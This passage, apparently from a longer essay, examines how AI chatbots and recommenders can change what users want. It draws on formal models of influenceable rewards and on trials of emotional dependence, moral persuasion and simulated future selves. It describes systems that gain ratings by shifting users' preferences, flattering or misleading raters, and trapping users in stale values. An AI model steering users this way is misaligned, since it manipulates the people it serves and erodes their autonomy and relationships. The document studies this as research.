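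Brennan's own proposal avoids the problem by spreading the steps over generations. Each generation would accept only moderate enhancements, which would gradually become normal. Eventually people would have abilities that seem radical to us, without anyone having changed radically from their own starting point. To make this work, Brennan sets that starting point at age two or later and has some of the enhancements take place before birth or in early childhood. No adult would then lose her values. But parents would be choosing a mind for a child who would probably be glad of whichever one they chose, as is the case when parents decide about a cochlear implant. Brennan admits that the proposal will disappoint most transhumanists, who, like Irene, are unlikely to live long enough to benefit from it.

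## Living with AI that changes what people want

Irene can refuse each step before she takes it, but people whose lives change because of AI may never face a choice like hers. Leila, for example, is a translator who lives alone and starts using a chatbot to check her German. One evening she mentions that a client was rude to her, and the reply is kind. A year later she tells the chatbot about most of her bad days and rarely rings her friend Jo. She never decided to replace Jo, and Ullmann-Margalit would say that she had drifted. Such drift may be common. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions, which suggests that people mostly find emotional support by accident while talking to general products such as ChatGPT.

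### Experiences, preferences and options

Leila has had the new experience of telling her troubles to a chatbot that answers at once and never gets tired. Her preferences have changed, since she would now rather type than ring. Her social conditions have changed too, because Jo has also started confiding in a chatbot and has filled the evenings she used to keep for Leila.

The experience is probably less new than it sounds. Leila has confided in friends, kept a diary and chatted with strangers online, so she could have formed a fair idea of it beforehand, in the way Kind describes. It would be harder to imagine spending forty years with an AI companion, which nobody has yet done.

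How much Leila's changed preferences matter depends on which ones changed. *Constructive Alignment* sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that make up a person's identity, and values. A preference for typing over phoning belongs to the first two. If she also stopped believing that friends should rely on each other, one of her values would have changed, and she would be closer to what Paul calls personal transformation.

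The loss of Jo's free evenings doesn't meet any part of Paul's definition. It isn't a new kind of experience, and it could happen to someone whose values never changed and who had never used a chatbot. But it might matter more to Leila than the other two effects, because she could still be unable to return to her old life even if her old preferences came back. It also makes her behaviour harder to interpret, since she may chat every evening because she has come to prefer it or because she has nobody to ring.

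Leila's year therefore counts as transformative only if the experience was new enough and her core values changed. Carel and Kidd argue that a gradual change can still be deep. The experiences that recommendation systems provide will often not be new enough. *Constructive Alignment* mentions YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. The fan's life may be very different afterwards, but watching another music video is a familiar kind of experience.

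A company chose what to train Leila's chatbot to do, and that choice may affect what she comes to want, even though she didn't make it.

### How a system can gain by changing its user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. Training pushes the system towards whatever earns the highest total score. Using these scores to represent what a user wants means assuming that the user will always want the same things.

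Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption and let the scores also depend on the user's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same person may then score the same step differently at different times, and the model has no rule for which score should count.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at 100. If every rating counts at the time Bob gives it, the total is positive from the third theory onwards, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

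A milder case works in the same way. Suppose that an app suggests each evening that Leila either ring Jo or chat with the app, and that she always does what it suggests. After three evenings of chatting, her preferences change. With numbers invented for the purpose, she values an evening like this:

| | Ringing Jo | Chatting with the app |
|---|---|---|
| By her original preferences | 6 | 2 |
| By her later preferences | 1 | 9 |

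Over ten evenings, an app that always suggests Jo scores 10 × 6 = 60. An app that always suggests chatting scores 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69. If the company trains the app to get the highest ratings over ten evenings, the app will tend to change Leila's preferences, even if nobody intended that.

The company could train the app to look less far ahead. Over seven evenings, both policies score 42, and over fewer, the policy of suggesting Jo scores higher. Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't always prevent harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. For example, clickbait gets clicks right away, and people only later stop trusting the recommendations. YouTube explored looking further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

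### Whose ratings should count

The result also depends on which of Leila's preferences judge the ten evenings:

| Preferences used | Always Jo | Always chatting |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 60 | 69 |
| Initial | 60 | 20 |
| Final | 60 | 90 |
| Initial and final, weighted equally | 60 | 55 |

Judging every evening by her final preferences gives the app the most to gain from changing her, because her new tastes then count for the first three evenings too. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare replies after reading them. A reply can win by flattering or misleading the person judging it.

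Serving Leila's initial preferences protects her here, but only because she started using the app while she still valued Jo. If she had downloaded it after a year of chatting, her initial preferences would be those in the second row of the first table. The app would then steer her towards chatting even if she began to miss Jo. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also show that serving initial preferences can change people. In a case they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was miserable.

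The equal weighting favours Jo, but some others don't. If Leila's initial preferences have weight *w*, chatting scores 90 − 70*w*, which is more than 60 whenever *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. The result of Pettigrew's weighting of selves also depends on the weights chosen, but Marta would at least have set her own. Here the company would set them, and it may earn more when Leila chats.

Another option is to use the preferences Leila would have had if the app hadn't influenced her. These can change over time, so she isn't held to her old ones. But then the app can't help her become better than she would have been anyway. It is also hard to know what she would have wanted without the app if Jo and most of her other friends use similar ones.

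The most cautious proposal from Carroll and colleagues is that a system should act only in ways that every version of the user would rate at least as highly as being left alone. Suppose Leila would read if left alone, and both versions of her value an evening's reading at 4, or 40 for ten evenings. Six evenings with Jo and four with the app would score 44 by her original preferences and 42 by her later ones, so both versions could accept that mixture. If both versions valued reading at 5, no mixture would satisfy them both, and the app should do nothing. Bob's system should also do nothing, since one version of him objects to every conspiracy theory.

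None of these rules distinguishes good influence from bad. If the second column of Leila's first table were headed "Practising the piano", the same numbers would fit someone who dislikes her first few lessons and then grows to love playing, and many people would want the app to persist. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose numbers could also fit a story where the influence seems welcome. They conclude that this problem would remain even if a system knew exactly what people wanted and how their wants would change. They describe CEV as an attempt to identify the correct set of preferences, which requires a value judgement that their model can't provide.

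### Whole populations

Tomašev and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to whole populations, with the added assumption that an assistant pulls its user's values towards its own estimate of them. Their users also learn from their surroundings, which keep changing. For a single user and a steady rate of change, they derive how far the user's values fall behind the ones that would suit the surroundings:

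lag = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*)

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is the fraction by which it updates its estimate at each step, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience. With their usual settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. Raising *λ* to 0.5 would reduce the 40-step lag to 24.

Users in the model may not notice the lag, because they stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches their own values. If the user and the assistant are equally out of date, they keep agreeing. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and flattery makes it harder to escape.

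The model assumes that a user gains by having values that suit the surroundings. That may be true of attitudes to a new technology, but in a country that is becoming crueller, it is better for a person's values to lag behind. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty. *Constructive Alignment* instead says that changes in people's values should be free of manipulation, grounded in fact and endorsed on reflection. The first two conditions would help Bob. If the influence that changes people also makes them endorse the change, as Dracula's bite does, the third is less useful.

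### Effects on mood and dependence

Models can show that a system could gain by changing people, but not how much existing systems do so. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), is probably the largest controlled study of this question so far. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned each participant to one of these versions, and to discussing either emotional topics or politics.

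The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Other trials provide little evidence on loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants, and its estimate was too uncertain to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

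Kirk and colleagues found clearer effects on dependence. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people with the warm versions still reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and they finished with about a 6-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship. Across the trial, 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version rather than political ones with a cold version.

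These people differ from Paul's vampires, who are delighted with what they have become. Someone who wants a thing more while enjoying it less can tell a researcher so, and a company that asked would learn that something had gone wrong. But it wouldn't learn this if it asked only after the first conversation, when the warm versions were most appealing. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's reactions to single conversations.

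A longer or more natural trial might give different results. This one lasted only four weeks and measured mostly intentions and feelings. The AI was also much less capable than the models people use now. The most direct measure of behaviour was whether people chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took extra time. Some 44% did, but this may partly reflect politeness, which many people show to machines. In a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, people were about half as likely to say goodbye, though Kirk and colleagues hadn't assigned participants to the two groups at random.

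AI companions may not be unusually habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

OpenAI and MIT ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports that people who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The trial did assign topics at random. Compared with people who could talk about anything, those given personal topics became slightly lonelier but tended to be less emotionally dependent. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review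 of the wider literature, concludes that researchers have documented dependence in some groups of users but haven't established how much of it chatbots cause across the population.

### Effects on preferences

Shi and colleagues used the trial with OpenAI to study a preference directly. At the start and end, they asked people whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and separately whether they would choose a human. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had been talking about:

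| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The conversations probably caused much of the shift, because it differed between topics. If people had been warming to AI because of the news, the non-personal group should have changed too. But the analysis leaves out most of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many because they skipped tasks or surveys. Nobody checked whether the participants later confided in fewer people.

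The shift may also have come from learning rather than from a change in what people wanted. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. But people who had talked to the AI also raised their opinion of the emotional support it could offer, including those who had originally asked for a human. Someone who always wanted a sympathetic listener might choose an AI after finding it better at this than they expected, without any change in their values.

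The change can still be harmful. A person who chooses a chatbot for good reasons each time can lose touch with friends. Also, the human alternative in these experiments was a stranger, not somebody like Jo.

### Whether values change

Most of this research didn't try to measure values. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists research questions for the OpenAI trial about loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use, but none about what people think is important in life. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with the warm versions made people slightly more likely to believe that AI is conscious. This is a change in belief rather than values, though it might later affect how they think people should treat AI.

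Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed eight cases. In four, they talked to a chatbot with instructions to change their rating. In the others, a neutral chatbot avoided moral questions. People rated the cases again straight afterwards and about two weeks later:

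| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shifts lasted, which is striking after such short conversations. But the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is a worry because extreme ratings tend to move that way when people repeat them, even if nobody has argued with them, and the neutral cases were already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants rated both chatbots as equally convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still give the same rating.

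The title overstates the study's findings. People changed their minds about particular cases but wanted about as much punishment as before. Someone may decide that one manager's favouritism wasn't so bad and still value fairness as much as ever. The chatbot also had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary assistant may not have. There is evidence that AI can change moral judgements for at least two weeks, but none of these studies measured a lasting change in people's core values.

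### Talking to a simulated future self

AI might also help people anticipate changes. In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) tested an early system that lets people chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. Users aged 18 to 30 describe their past, the people they love, and the career, family and daily life they hope to have. A language model turns the answers into a life story, and another program ages their photograph. In an experiment with 344 people, those who talked to their simulated future self for 10 to 30 minutes became less anxious and felt more connected to the person they would be. The comparison groups talked to an ordinary chatbot, only answered the questions about their life, or did neither.

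The life story comes from the user's own hopes. In one example, a person who wants to teach biology in Boston gets memories of a rewarding teaching career, including one of a struggling student who finally passes. The instructions to the model also describe the older self as successful. The user may well find this comforting, but learns little about whether teaching would suit them.

A later version involved decisions closer to those Paul discusses. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were torn between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some met a future self who had taken one of the options. Others met two future selves, one for each option, and another group also met a third, who had taken an option the participant hadn't suggested. A control group thought the decision over in their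 usual way.

Of the 38 people who met both future selves, 13 switched from one option to the other, compared with 4 of the 37 in the control group. Of the 40 who met a third future self, 8 chose its unexpected option, compared with 1 person in the control group who chose a new option. Meeting a single future self seemed to make people more likely to choose its option, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

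Suggesting an option is useful even if the accompanying story is wrong. A person choosing between medicine and engineering might never have thought of teaching bioengineering, but can look into it once someone suggests it. Irene would have benefited similarly from anyone who could move an item from her catch-all to her list.

The stories themselves are weaker evidence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote the instructions so that every choice turned out well, and they say the system can't predict what will happen. The would-be doctor therefore meets a contented doctor and a contented engineer. Even if both portraits were accurate, the would-be doctor, like the deaf girl's parents, would still be choosing between two lives that would each seem good to the person living it.

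Better technology may make the stories more convincing without making them more accurate. *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared text, voice and moving-image versions of a conversation with a simulated future self in an experiment with 92 people. All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves, and their effects did not differ significantly. People who found the conversation more persuasive and realistic tended to feel more connected afterwards, but a false story can also be persuasive and realistic.

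None of these experiments compared a simulated self's account with what the person later felt. Researchers could test this by asking the system to predict, on a scale from 1 to 10, how satisfied each user would be three years after choosing. They could then compare its errors with those of the user's own prediction and of the average rating from people who had already made the same choice. The speed-dating study suggests that the average would be hard to beat. A system might beat it by using reports from people who resembled the user, but it would work differently from one that builds a story out of the user's hopes.

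An accurate forecast could still mislead someone if the system helped make it come true. Suppose Leila asks the app how she would feel if she chatted with it every evening and stopped ringing Jo. It predicts that by the end of the week she would value her evenings at 9. By her figures, this is correct, because three evenings with the app would change what she wants.
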